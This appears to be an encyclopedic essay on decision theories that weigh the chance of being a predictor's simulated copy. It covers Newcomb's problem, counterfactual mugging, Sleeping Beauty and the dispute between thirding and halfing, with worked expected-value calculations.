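# Decision theories that weight choices by the number of simulated copies of the agent

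## Predictors, simulated copies and the theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how people ought to choose when they are unsure of the outcome. Some of its hardest problems involve a predictor, an imagined being that forecasts a person's decision very accurately and sets the payoffs accordingly. Philosophers usually call this being the Predictor or Newcomb's Demon, while informal writers often call it Omega.

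Omega could predict a person's choice by running a simulation of her so detailed that the simulated person thinks the same thoughts and sees the same room. Someone facing such an Omega cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Several proposed decision theories start from this uncertainty and weight each possibility according to the number of simulated copies. "Simulation-weighted" describes this whole family and is not the name of one published theory.

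### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the standard example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. A person sees two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all of this, including that Omega is seldom wrong. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the order of events matters a good deal, because the person has ample time to think after Omega has filled the box or left it empty. On the ordinary reading, her deliberation therefore cannot affect what is inside.

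| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box. If p is her probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

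Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is treated as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is excellent evidence about what the box contains, even though it has no effect on the contents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if Omega is right only 75 percent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

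The obvious complaint against CDT is that its followers get $1,000 while one-boxers get $1 million. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrational people, and that each one-boxer would still have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes. EDT has problems too. Suppose an inherited condition causes both an illness and a liking for some pleasant habit. Indulging the habit is then a sign of the illness, and a simple application of EDT recommends giving it up, even though doing so cures nobody. Some defenders of EDT argue that it escapes this result, because a person who notices her own inclination already has all the evidence of illness that the act could provide. Neal notes that 57 years of argument over Newcomb's problem have not produced a consensus.

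This stalemate explains much of the interest in simulated copies. Many people want a theory that lets an agent get the million in Newcomb's problem without also requiring her to give up the harmless habit. If the agent might herself be the simulation that Omega consults, ordinary causal reasoning may be enough to achieve both.

### The best policy in advance

One can also ask which rule of choice, or policy, is best to have in advance, rather than which act is best now. The best policy in advance, called the *ex ante* optimal policy in the technical literature, is the one with the highest expected payoff before the problem begins, counting Omega's response to the policy. A policy may involve chance, such as "one-box with probability 0.9". In Newcomb's problem, the best policy in advance is to one-box every time.

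The phrase "before the problem began" raises a difficulty. If Omega bases its prediction on the person's DNA at birth, anyone who picks a policy after she is born is too late to influence the prediction, and a causal theorist will recommend two-boxing even as a policy. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by valuing a policy evidentially, that is, by the payoff to expect given that the person has the policy.

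Causal theorists can accept that one-boxing is the better policy, and that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to one-box. They can still hold that when she stands in front of the boxes, the rational act is to take both.

In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends the same act as the best policy, and only CDT disagrees with it. Both theories disagree with the best policy in counterfactual mugging, a problem introduced in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega is perfectly honest and will never come back. It now explains all this to her, says that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

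Judged before the toss, a policy of giving is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged after the toss, giving costs $100 and brings no benefit at all. CDT recommends refusing, because handing over the money causes only a loss. EDT recommends refusing as well: she already knows that the coin landed tails, so her giving is no evidence that she will receive anything. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* records both verdicts and contrasts them with updateless decision theory, whose followers act on the policy that looked best before they learned how things turned out. They pay.

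Nesov notes that if she had known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she refused Omega. She would then have had an ordinary reason to pay on tails. But she did not know, so she has no contract. Both sides of the dispute accept that people disposed to pay do better on average than people disposed to refuse, and that she has learned she lost the coin toss. They disagree about whether she should choose based on the average or on what she now knows.

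### Not knowing which copy one is

A self-locating belief is a belief about which person, copy or moment in the world one is. It differs from a belief about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes an example of this difference from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and no further description of the world would help.

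The best-known puzzle about how confident to be in such beliefs is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

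Thirding, also known as the self-indication assumption, makes Sleeping Beauty's credence in being at a given waking proportional to the expected number of times that waking occurs, which gives heads a probability of one third. Halfing keeps each possible world's prior probability and divides it equally among the wakings in that world, which leaves heads at one half. Conitzer (2015) observes in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that halfers differ over how to extend their view beyond the Sleeping Beauty problem and do not always spell out a full generalisation.

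The Sleeping Beauty puzzle also arises in Newcomb's problem, with copies in place of wakings. Suppose Omega tosses a coin to decide how to fill the opaque box. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the person and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. The person therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails (once as the simulation and once as herself), just as Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails.

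### Ratifiable policies

When there are several copies, a causal reasoner has to form an expectation about what the others do, because the effect of her act may depend on theirs. The usual approach is to look for ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if a causal agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate at any single decision point. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, traces the idea to Richard Jeffrey, an evidential decision theorist who introduced it to handle cases like Newcomb's problem.

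Plain Newcomb, with no simulations and an Omega that is always right, gives a short example:

- She expects to two-box, so she expects an empty opaque box; switching to one-boxing would lower her payoff from $1,000 to $0, and two-boxing is ratifiable.
- She expects to one-box, so she expects a full opaque box; switching to two-boxing would raise her payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000, and one-boxing is not ratifiable.

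A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. Suppose Omega simulates a person pressing one of two buttons and then lets the original press one too. The original receives $10 if both press left, $1 if both press right, and nothing if they differ. Always pressing left is ratifiable, but so is always pressing right, because a copy who expects the other to press right would turn $1 into nothing by pressing left. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Cooper and colleagues model a version played by twins who reason in much the same way, and find three ratifiable policies: never cooperating, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. The policy at 0.88 is the best in advance, while the policy at 0.36 is the worst available. Some other problems have no ratifiable policy.

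### What a simulation-weighted procedure computes

In a simulation-weighted procedure, the person first lists the decision points at which she might now be, such as "I am the original" and "I am the simulation". She then gives each point a weight that depends on how many copies of her there are and where they are. Finally, for each act open to her, she multiplies the expected payoff at each point by that point's weight and adds up the results. She chooses the act with the largest total.

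The steps don't specify what she should assume about the other copies while she imagines herself acting, and two versions of the procedure differ on this. Here w(s) is the weight of decision point s.

- **Causal version:** the value of act *a* is the sum, over all points s, of w(s) × the expected payoff if this copy does *a* at s and every other copy does what she already expected it to do.
- **Evidential version:** the value of act *a* is the sum, over all points s, of w(s) × the expected payoff if this copy does *a* at s and every other copy does *a* as well.

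Take Newcomb's problem with an Omega that runs exactly one simulation and fills the box if the simulated person one-boxes. Suppose she gives equal weight to being the original and being the simulation, and suppose that in either case what she cares about is how much money the original ends up with. (Someone who cared only about her own fate would reason differently, since a simulation has nothing to spend money on.)

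In the causal version, if she is the simulation, one-boxing causes Omega to put in the million, so it is $1,000,000 better than two-boxing. If she is the original, one-boxing forgoes $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This involves no backward causation, because the simulated choice happens before Omega fills the box. This change alone in what she believes about herself makes one-boxing ratifiable and two-boxing unratifiable.

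In the evidential version, both copies make the same choice. If the agent one-boxes, the original receives $1,000,000, whichever of the two she is. If she two-boxes, the original receives $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore $999,000, the same as the difference between the two policies when evaluated in advance. This result does not depend on the weights, so a split of 90 to 10 would give the same answer.

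The versions agree in that case, but they can disagree in others. In the game with the two buttons, a person who expects her copy to press right will press right herself under the causal version, because that yields a total of $1 rather than $0. Under the evidential version, she compares $10 for pressing left with $1 for pressing right, so she presses left. The evidential version avoids the bad equilibrium, but it does so by treating her act as though it made the other copy act the same way. A causal theorist will regard that as the same mistake she rejected in EDT.

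Counterfactual mugging shows why the approach appeals to people beyond those interested in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the person and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. Someone who hears "tails" might then be the original, if the coin did land tails, or the simulation, if it landed heads. With equal weights, giving the $100 is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This matches the figure calculated before the toss, but she reaches it by considering only what her act would do, not a policy she might have adopted earlier. Both versions of the approach give the same sum, because exactly one copy makes the decision whether the coin lands heads or tails.

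The choice of weights is separate from the choice between causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT), but some combinations work better together than others. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study CDT paired with a general form of thirding and EDT paired with a general form of halfing, as alternatives to picking the best policy in advance. EDT already evaluates a choice as if all the copies make it, so giving a world extra weight because it contains more copies can credit the same payoff to the agent's choice more than once.

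Members of the family also differ over whether a simulation must actually take place. Neal argues that it must, so the person should one-box if Omega predicts her choice by simulating her thoughts but two-box if Omega relies on statistics about people like her. Cooper and colleagues consider treating Omega's prediction as though it were a copy of the person even without a simulation, because the prediction will match whatever she does.

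## The argument that you may be the predictor's simulation

Some people who accept causal decision theory still think that a person facing Newcomb's problem should take only one box, because she might be the simulation that Omega uses to make its prediction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Omega can predict a person's choice very accurately only by simulating her.
2. The simulated person cannot tell that she is a simulation.
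3. Anyone who faces the boxes should therefore have some real credence, q, that she is the simulation.
4. If she is the simulation, she wants the original to end up with as much money as possible.

Ordinary causal reasoning does the rest. The calculation is the one given earlier for equal weights, with q in place of one half, so one-boxing is better than two-boxing by

q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000.

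| Credence q in being the simulation | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $499,500 |
| 1/10 | $99,100 |
| 1/100 | $9,010 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 1/10,000 | −$899.90 |

The break-even credence is 1/1001, or just under 0.1 percent, so she doesn't have to think it likely that she is a simulation. The credence needed is this low only because one prize is 1,000 times the other. Neal notes that some writers reduce this ratio to 100 or 10, which raises the break-even credence to 1/101 or 1/11.

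She also doesn't need to know what her other copy does. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an undated forum post by a mathematics student, takes q to be one half and gives even odds to each choice the other copy might make. Two-boxing is then worth $250,750 and one-boxing $750,250, which again differ by $499,500. The difference would be the same for any other odds on the other copy's choice, because the second box adds $1,000 if she is the original, whether or not the million is there, and one-boxing adds $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, whatever the original chooses.

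### Origins, and the worry about backward causation

The argument goes back at least to 2005, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered it as a solution to Newcomb's problem in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal made the same argument in a 2006 paper about what people can infer from their own existence and position in the world. He finds it strange that philosophers had come so close to it without noticing. David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the ideal way to predict whether he would take his thousand dollars was to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and watch, but he didn't ask how he would know that he wasn't the replica. The student who wrote the forum post also came up with the argument independently, and learned about the earlier versions from a comment.

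Another commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a causal theorist can't let a decision influence an earlier prediction. The student replied that the simulation chooses first, Omega then makes its prediction, and the original chooses last, so every cause comes before its effect.

A commenter compared not knowing which copy you are to knowing from family lore that you are descended from a famous person, but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild. People can reason causally despite that kind of uncertainty. Given the timeline, the argument doesn't seem to require backward causation. The more serious objections are to its four steps.

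### Does accurate prediction require a simulation?

The first commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that the solution depends on its first step, and doubted that predicting someone's behaviour requires emulating her completely.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that an Omega that can always predict a person's choice must be able to predict everything about her, since anything about her could affect that choice. If Omega couldn't predict some process in her head, she could defeat Omega by basing her choice on that process. For example, she might decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, which (as Neal says of this method) she is unlikely to know until she does the sum. Aaronson later called Newcomb's problem "you-complete", adapting a term from computer science.

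But this only shows that Omega would need a simulation to predict everyone, including people who choose in perverse ways. Many accurate predictions don't require simulation. We can know that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without simulating any moves. Someone reading a computer program can sometimes prove what it will print without running it, for example if the program does a long calculation, discards the result and prints "one box".

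A defender of the first step can reply that only the last line of that program matters, and that the reader has in effect run that line. Deliberating about Newcomb's problem involves much more of a person's mind, and a model that captured all of that might be hard to distinguish from the person. That may be right about some people, but it is a psychological claim that doesn't follow from the meaning of prediction.

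Neal himself describes a case in which Omega could predict accurately without running simulations. If everyone who met Omega were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, and Omega could be right every time just by working out which choice is rational. Neal excludes this case by requiring that some people take one box and others take two. High accuracy could therefore show that Omega runs simulations only if the people it predicts reason differently from one another and sometimes erratically.

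Neal thinks that predicting choices with an accuracy like 99.99 percent requires simulating thought. A person's choice might depend on whether she happens to recall a particular memory while deliberating, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Statistics about other people can't capture such things, so Omega would have to simulate her brain and the room she is sitting in.

It's unclear whether anyone could ever simulate a person accurately enough for this argument. Under classical physics it would be possible in principle, since Omega could measure every molecule as precisely as it liked. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect duplicate, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A good simulation might still be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain. Neal guesses that Omega could in principle create a conscious being quite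 similar to the person, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

### A statistical Omega and a simulating one

For Neal, the statistical Omega and the simulating one pose two different Newcomb problems, and CDT gives the right answer to both.

His statistical Omega sorts people into categories and learns how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80 percent of people are in a category where 5 percent one-box, and the other 20 percent are in a category where 55 percent do. If Omega always predicted the more common choice in each category, it would correctly predict about 73 percent of the one-boxers and 89 percent of the two-boxers. It can make these rates equal by always predicting one-boxing for the smaller category and randomly predicting it 13.9 percent of the time for the larger one. It then correctly predicts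 about 77 percent of each group, far above the 50.05 percent at which EDT begins to recommend one-boxing.

Omega can't learn these figures with a survey, because what people say they would do for a hypothetical million dollars doesn't reliably predict what they would actually do. It would have to offer the boxes to a sample of people, falsely telling them that it had a record of accurate predictions, until it had enough data to predict accurately. Neal admits that this would be expensive and unethical, but it requires only existing technology.

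A little evidence suggests that crude statistics would be good enough to predict choices in a Newcomb problem. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choices in a small-stakes version, and 65 percent of them took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on answers to earlier questions in the session, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

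For the statistical case to be a real Newcomb problem, Neal has to assume that the person lacks some information, such as which category she belongs to. If she knew her category and how often Omega predicts one-boxing for it, she would already know the chance that the million was there. Her own choice would give her no further evidence, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does.

Neal's most vivid example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, what they have read and how closely their members are related to one another, and some of these differences correlate with how people choose in Newcomb's problem. Omega might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The person choosing doesn't know which, but she knows that Omega's predictions are 80 percent accurate. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is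 worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Neal recommends two-boxing. He thinks that if she found out exactly how her background was connected to the prediction, it would be obvious that she should take the extra $1,000. Since this is true of every connection she might discover, he concludes that she should also take it before she discovers any of them.

To strengthen the intuition, he describes an impersonal version in which Omega makes one prediction for the whole population. Omega fills everyone's opaque box if most people would one-box, and leaves them all empty if most would not. Someone who considers herself typical will regard her own choice as evidence about the majority, so EDT can still recommend one-boxing. But one-boxers can't argue here that two-boxing leaves people poorer, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents and each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each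 one-boxer.

A committed evidential theorist can resist these arguments. Suppose that a gene explains both the choice and the prediction, and that by chance the person can pay $500 to find out whether she has it. Neal points out that she would take both boxes whatever the result, so she might as well take both now and save the money. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, had already answered a similar earlier argument. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns the result, so she faces two different problems and can rationally choose differently in them. Neal's examples show that a Newcomb problem can arise without any simulation, but they don't settle what an evidential theorist should do in one.

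With a simulating Omega, Neal's figure is the $499,500 calculated above. He adds that it doesn't depend on Omega's accuracy, while the evidential advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 multiplied by that accuracy. When Omega is less accurate, the evidential reasoner has less reason to expect the two copies to match.

Neal says that he leaves out the person who suspects Omega of running a simulation but isn't sure. This is a large omission, because even a small credence in the simulation is enough to favor one-boxing. Let s be her probability that Omega runs one simulation, and 1 − s her probability that it uses only statistics. Halfing makes q equal to s/2, and thirding makes it s/(1 + s). One-boxing is better once s is above 2/1001 under halfing, or 1/1000 under thirding. So she should follow Neal's advice to take both boxes only if she is at least 99.8 percent sure there is no simulation.

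For someone facing an ordinary experimenter today, that much confidence seems reasonable, since nobody is close to simulating a brain. It would be harder to justify for someone facing a being with unexplained powers. Mediocre accuracy from the predictor wouldn't completely reassure her either, because, as Neal mentions, a good simulation could still produce poor predictions if a careless assistant sometimes filled the boxes wrongly.

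### What counts as a copy

The second step of the argument is easiest to defend when the simulation is perfect. In a version on the website Constructor Theory, the chooser is an automaton. Neither the automaton nor its simulation can know which one it is, because otherwise the two would know different things and the simulation wouldn't be perfect. Each must therefore consider it possible that the boxes are still empty and that its choice will determine what goes into them.

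The usual story requires the person to trust Omega, but Omega falsely tells the simulation that the boxes are already filled. Omega could avoid the falsehood by saying, "Either I am simulating you in order to predict you, or I have already made my prediction." That is true for both copies, but it also changes what the person knows. Neal accepts that someone could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the person is supposed to be certain that the boxes are ready. On that view, he says, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible.

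Neal also relies on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a system does, not what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed simulation of a person is conscious and its experience is just like hers. If it is false, the simulation might be a "zombie" that behaves like a person but has no experiences. She could then conclude that she can't be the simulation, because she has experiences. Neal thinks she should treat a zombie simulation like any other statistical method and take both boxes.

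A causal agent who wants to use the argument needs a way to find copies of herself in the world, and critics complain that nobody knows how to specify one. It isn't obvious why a simulation should count as a copy and a prediction on paper shouldn't. Intermediate cases include a simulation that leaves out half her memories and one that runs in encrypted form so that no observer could recognise it. Some of these critics prefer updateless decision theory, in which the agent asks how strongly other things in the world correlate with her decision and doesn't have to decide what counts as a copy. But nobody has fully worked out how to measure that correlation either. These critics answer that any reasoner needs an account of uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts anyway, and they hope to get the correlations from it without extra work.

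Cooper and colleagues suggest that a mere prediction could count as a copy. They use a much more generous test, on which perhaps the agent should identify with anything that behaves as she does. She might then be "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind". They distinguish exact copies, which have all the same observations as the agent, from decision-theoretic copies, which only have to act as she does in the relevant situations, but their mathematical framework doesn't separate the two.

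In this argument, the agent can influence either the act or the prediction but doesn't know which, whereas in functional decision theory and its relatives one choice controls both.

The two positions lead to different choices in the town of Norwegians and Italians. Cooper and colleagues model an imperfect Omega as the mixture of simulation and random filling described earlier. An accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to simulating the agent with probability 0.6, because the random fillings are right half the time and contribute the remaining 0.2. With their thirding weights, the agent's credence in being the simulation is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Causal reasoning then favours one-boxing by 0.375 × $1,000,000 − 0.625 × $1,000 = $374,375. For the same town and accuracy, Neal thinks two-boxing is better by $1,000.

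Under the generous test, the person doesn't need to know how Omega works, and questions about consciousness don't arise because only behaviour counts. But the test may lose part of the simulation argument's appeal, which was the hope of getting the million without giving up the harmless habit that accompanies an inherited illness. A gene that accompanies the habit 80 percent of the time matches behaviour about as well as Omega's prediction does in the town. If that match is close enough for the person to think she might be the prediction, someone has to explain why she shouldn't think she might be the gene.

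One possible answer is that a prediction represents her choice and a gene doesn't. In the town, however, Omega may have only looked up her name on a list of church members, and a list doesn't seem to be any more of a copy of her than a gene is. Neal's narrower test handles both cases easily, because neither the list nor the gene contains anyone thinking about boxes. But it makes the rational choice depend on facts about Omega's methods that the person may be unable to find out.

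### What a simulated person would want

In *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the student admits that the argument may fail at its last step. A commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, which returns to the same solution, asked what the simulated person will find when she opens the box. Another commenter suggested that the Predictor could end the simulation, since it would already have what it needed.

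Suppose that the person cares only about what happens to her. If she is the simulation, neither choice gets her any money, so she can ignore that possibility and choose as though she were the original. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, as it does in the ordinary problem, however large q is. Even if she is 99 percent sure that she is a simulation, she has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. She might even have a reason to delay choosing, if she expects Omega to switch her off as soon as she does. If Omega let the simulation enjoy some simulated money, a selfish simulation would want the extra $1,000 as well.

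Neal finds this person unrealistic. The simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's, and she is never sure that she isn't the original, so it would be bizarre for her to have no sympathy for the original. In a footnote, he also doubts that such indifference is coherent. Who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her future self. But every decision has its effects in the future, so her egoism would give her no goal to pursue.

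The footnote's conclusion is too hasty. A person's present self becomes her future self, whereas a simulation and its original share a past but neither becomes the other. An egoist can care about the first relationship and not the second. She would need to explain why continuity matters so much to her, but her position isn't incoherent.

Neal's own conditions for a Newcomb problem add to the difficulty, because one of them is that no participant cares what any other receives. If the original and the simulation count as different people, this condition seems to rule out the concern that the argument relies on. If they count as the same person, the concern is just self-interest, but the argument then depends on a claim about personal identity that causal decision theory doesn't supply. Neal's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma shows how much this concern matters. He imagines two embezzlers,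 Alice and Sue, each of whom can take an extra $1,000 by cancelling a $1,000,000 payment to the other. They may think very much alike, but they don't care about each other at all, and he concludes that each should take the $1,000.

The student gives a different reply: anyone designing an agent to maximize utility would want its simulations to work for the original. That is probably true, and it resolves the case of the automaton on the Constructor Theory site if its builders gave it the goal of getting puppies for the original. It helps less with a person whom nobody designed, because causal theorists already accept that a disposition to one-box is worth having without accepting that one-boxing is rational.

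Neal raises and sets aside a related worry that there may be no original at all. Someone who knows that Omega can simulate her thoughts might wonder whether the whole scenario is a simulation, with no real participant and no real money, in which case her choice earns no one anything. This possibility makes the gain and the loss less likely in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which choice is better.

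The last step also doesn't require the simulation to care about the original as much as she cares about herself. Suppose that, if she is the simulation, she values each dollar the original receives as much as c dollars of her own. The advantage of one-boxing becomes

q × c × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000.

When q is one half, this is positive as long as c is greater than 1/1000. At that threshold she would give up at most one dollar of her own for the original to receive $1,000, which many people would do for a stranger. With these prizes and odds, the argument fails only for someone who cares almost nothing about what happens to her original.

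## How much weight each simulation gets

When one box holds $1,000 and the other may hold $1,000,000, a person would make the same choice whether she gives herself a 1/2 or a 1/50 chance of being the simulation. The probability matters more when the prizes are closer in size or when Omega may run many simulations. Thirding and halfing can then lead to different choices.

Both rules turn a count of copies into a probability. Under thirding, the weight of a decision point s is

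w(s) = (expected number of times s occurs) ÷ (expected number of decision points of any kind).

Cooper and colleagues credit this formula to the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who proposed it in 1997. Under halfing, the weight is

w(s) = the sum, over all possible worlds, of (prior probability of the world) × (fraction of that world's decision points that are s).

Thirding adds up the copies in all the worlds and then divides once, while halfing divides within each world before adding. The two methods give the same weights if every world contains the same number of decision points.

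They disagree about the Omega described earlier that fills the opaque box at random on heads and follows a simulation of the person on tails, which makes it right 75 percent of the time. The person might be at any of three decision points:

| Decision point | Expected occurrences | Weight by thirding | Weight by halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, coin landed heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Original, coin landed tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
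| Simulation, coin landed tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Her credence in being the simulation is therefore 1/3 if she is a thirder and 1/4 if she is a halfer. A halfer reasons that she would face the boxes however the coin landed, so facing them is no evidence about the coin. A thirder replies that, on average, only a third of the copies who face the boxes are in the heads world.

### A larger visible prize

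With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, this disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Causal reasoning favours one-boxing by $332,667 with the thirding weights and by $249,250 with the halfing weights.

Now put $400,000 in the transparent box. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

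- by thirding, 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667;
- by halfing, 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000.

A causal halfer takes both boxes and ends up with $100,000 less on average than a causal thirder. The two choose differently whenever the transparent box holds between $333,333 and $500,000. The best policy to choose in advance switches from one-boxing to two-boxing at $500,000, as does the causal thirder's choice.

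The expected number of decision points in this problem is 1.5, and multiplying the thirder's $66,667 by 1.5 gives $100,000, the difference between the two policies in advance. The thirder's calculation counts each effect of her choice as often as she could have expected it to occur, then divides the total by the expected number of decision points, which can't turn a gain into a loss. Neal notes the same relation when Omega is certain to run one simulation. The causal advantage of $499,500 is half of $999,000 because two copies of the person are choosing, and each accounts for half of the difference. Cooper and colleagues prove a much more general version that doesn't depend on the details of the simulation.

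Halfing splits the weight of the tails world between two copies and leaves the weight of the heads world whole. Because it doesn't divide all the weights by the same number, it discounts the simulation's possible million more than the original's possible loss.

But the pairing may be at fault. An evidential halfer assumes that both copies choose alike, so she values one-boxing at 1/2 × $500,000 + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 and two-boxing at $650,000. She therefore one-boxes, and her values match those calculated for the policies in advance. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that evidential halfers and causal thirders generally reach the same decisions. Someone's choices therefore won't reveal which weights she uses.

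### Arguments for thirding

The weights need some independent support, because a belief can lead to profitable choices without being true. Most of the arguments concern Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

David Lewis defended halfing in 2001, arguing that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes because she knew on Sunday that she would. Adam Elga had argued for thirding by working backwards from the moment Beauty is told it is Monday. She would have woken on Monday whichever way the coin landed, so she should now give heads a probability of 1/2. The news rules out only a tails waking, so her credence in heads must have been lower before she heard it, and it works out to 1/3. A halfer who updates in the ordinary way would instead raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 on hearing the news.

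Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds it ridiculous that a halfer gives heads a probability of 2/3 once Beauty knows it is Monday, because she is then in the same position as anyone else who has slept well and has to guess the result of a fair coin toss. The same problem arises with Omega. If a halfer learned that she was the original, she would conclude that the coin had probably landed heads and that Omega had probably filled the box at random. A thirder would think heads and tails equally likely.

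In one of two stories Neal adds, a Prince sleeps in the same room as Beauty and wakes on both days however the coin lands, with the same loss of memory. When he wakes and sees Beauty awake, he gives heads a probability of 1/3, because she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails and had only an even chance if it landed heads. Beauty can talk to him and knows everything he knows, so it would be odd for her to disagree.

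The other story doesn't involve memory loss. A sailor who visits women in two ports tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. On heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never read. Someone who knows she is this sailor's child, but doesn't know the order of the cities, should give heads a probability of 1/3, since her birth was certain on tails and had a probability of 1/2 on heads.

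A halfer can accept this but deny that it applies to Beauty. The child might never have been born, so her existence is evidence about the coin, whereas Beauty was sure to wake. Neal answers that Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty are like two children of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday. Whether the comparison is good depends on one's view of personal identity, as does the argument over what a simulated person would want.

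Under Neal's preferred principle, full non-indexical conditioning, a person should take into account everything she remembers and experiences, however trivial, but only as evidence that *someone* has exactly those memories and experiences. She therefore doesn't need to ask "which one am I?" Suppose that Beauty sees a fly crawling up the wall. Tails gives two wakings, and so two chances for one with that fly, that heart rate and that train of thought, while heads gives only one. If any exact combination is very improbable, it is almost exactly twice as likely under tails as under heads, so Beauty's probability for heads is 1/3.

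This derivation depends on the two wakings differing in some detail. If the original sees the fly crawl up, a perfect simulation does too, so the second copy provides no second chance for the experience to occur. Neal's principle would then leave heads at 1/2, as halfing does. This argument for thirding is therefore weakest for exact copies, even though the claim that copies can't tell themselves apart is strongest for them. Neal regards exact repetition as arguably impossible for human beings and thinks a simulation of a person would be imperfect. Exact repetition is easy for an automaton or a computer program, and it's unclear even how many copies to count. In his later paper, Neal asks whether running a program on two computers in identical surroundings makes two conscious beings or one, and what to say about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors.

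### Arguments for halfing, and a compromise

The main objection to thirding is Nick Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Two theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A thirder considers the first theory a trillion times more probable because it predicts more observers. Almost no experiment could change her mind, since an error in the experiment would be more likely than the theory being false. Neal accepts the thirder's reasoning if the theories disagree only about how densely life fills a universe of a given size. If they disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks the example is too extreme to support a clear conclusion.

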